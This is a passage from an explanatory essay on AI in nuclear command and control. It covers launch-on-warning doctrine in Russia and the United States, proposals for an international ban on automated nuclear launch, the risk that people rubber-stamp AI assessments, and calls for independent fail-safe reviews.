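Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised that same month, allows for launch on warning. It lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, though it leaves the decision to the president. Russia also appears to have kept Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, a former senior commander of Russia's missile forces, as saying the system still works and has been improved.

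American policy also keeps the option of an early launch. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Montoya and Kemp quote, states that the United States can launch during an attack but does not rely on doing so, because its forces could survive a first strike. Three former heads of US Strategic Command have argued for giving up the option. However, SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that fear of falling behind in AI may lead a country to adopt launch on warning or launch under attack to preserve deterrence.

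Schwartz and Horowitz recommend a binding international ban on automated nuclear launch, which each country would write into its own law. They admit that compliance might be impossible to verify. A machine's launch rule is software, and a government could change it or switch off the human approval step without moving a missile. Cheating would still have worse consequences under a ban. They suggest that governments could also announce sanctions in advance against any country that builds such a system.

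A commitment to human control covers the launch decision, but the Cold War false alarms began earlier, in sensors, computers and messages. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, asks how much control leaders really have if they depend on AI assessments, or if AI has shortened the time for a decision so much that they can't make one without it.

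Recent wars give some reason for her concern. Keating cites a report by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI targeting system, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. They had the authority to reject its recommendations. A nuclear commander would have far stronger reasons to hesitate, but perhaps only minutes to decide.

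Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to hold regular, independent reviews of how its weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Reviewers would have to find out where AI is already in use and question the assumptions behind earlier safety checks, including that engineers can test a system adequately before it enters service.
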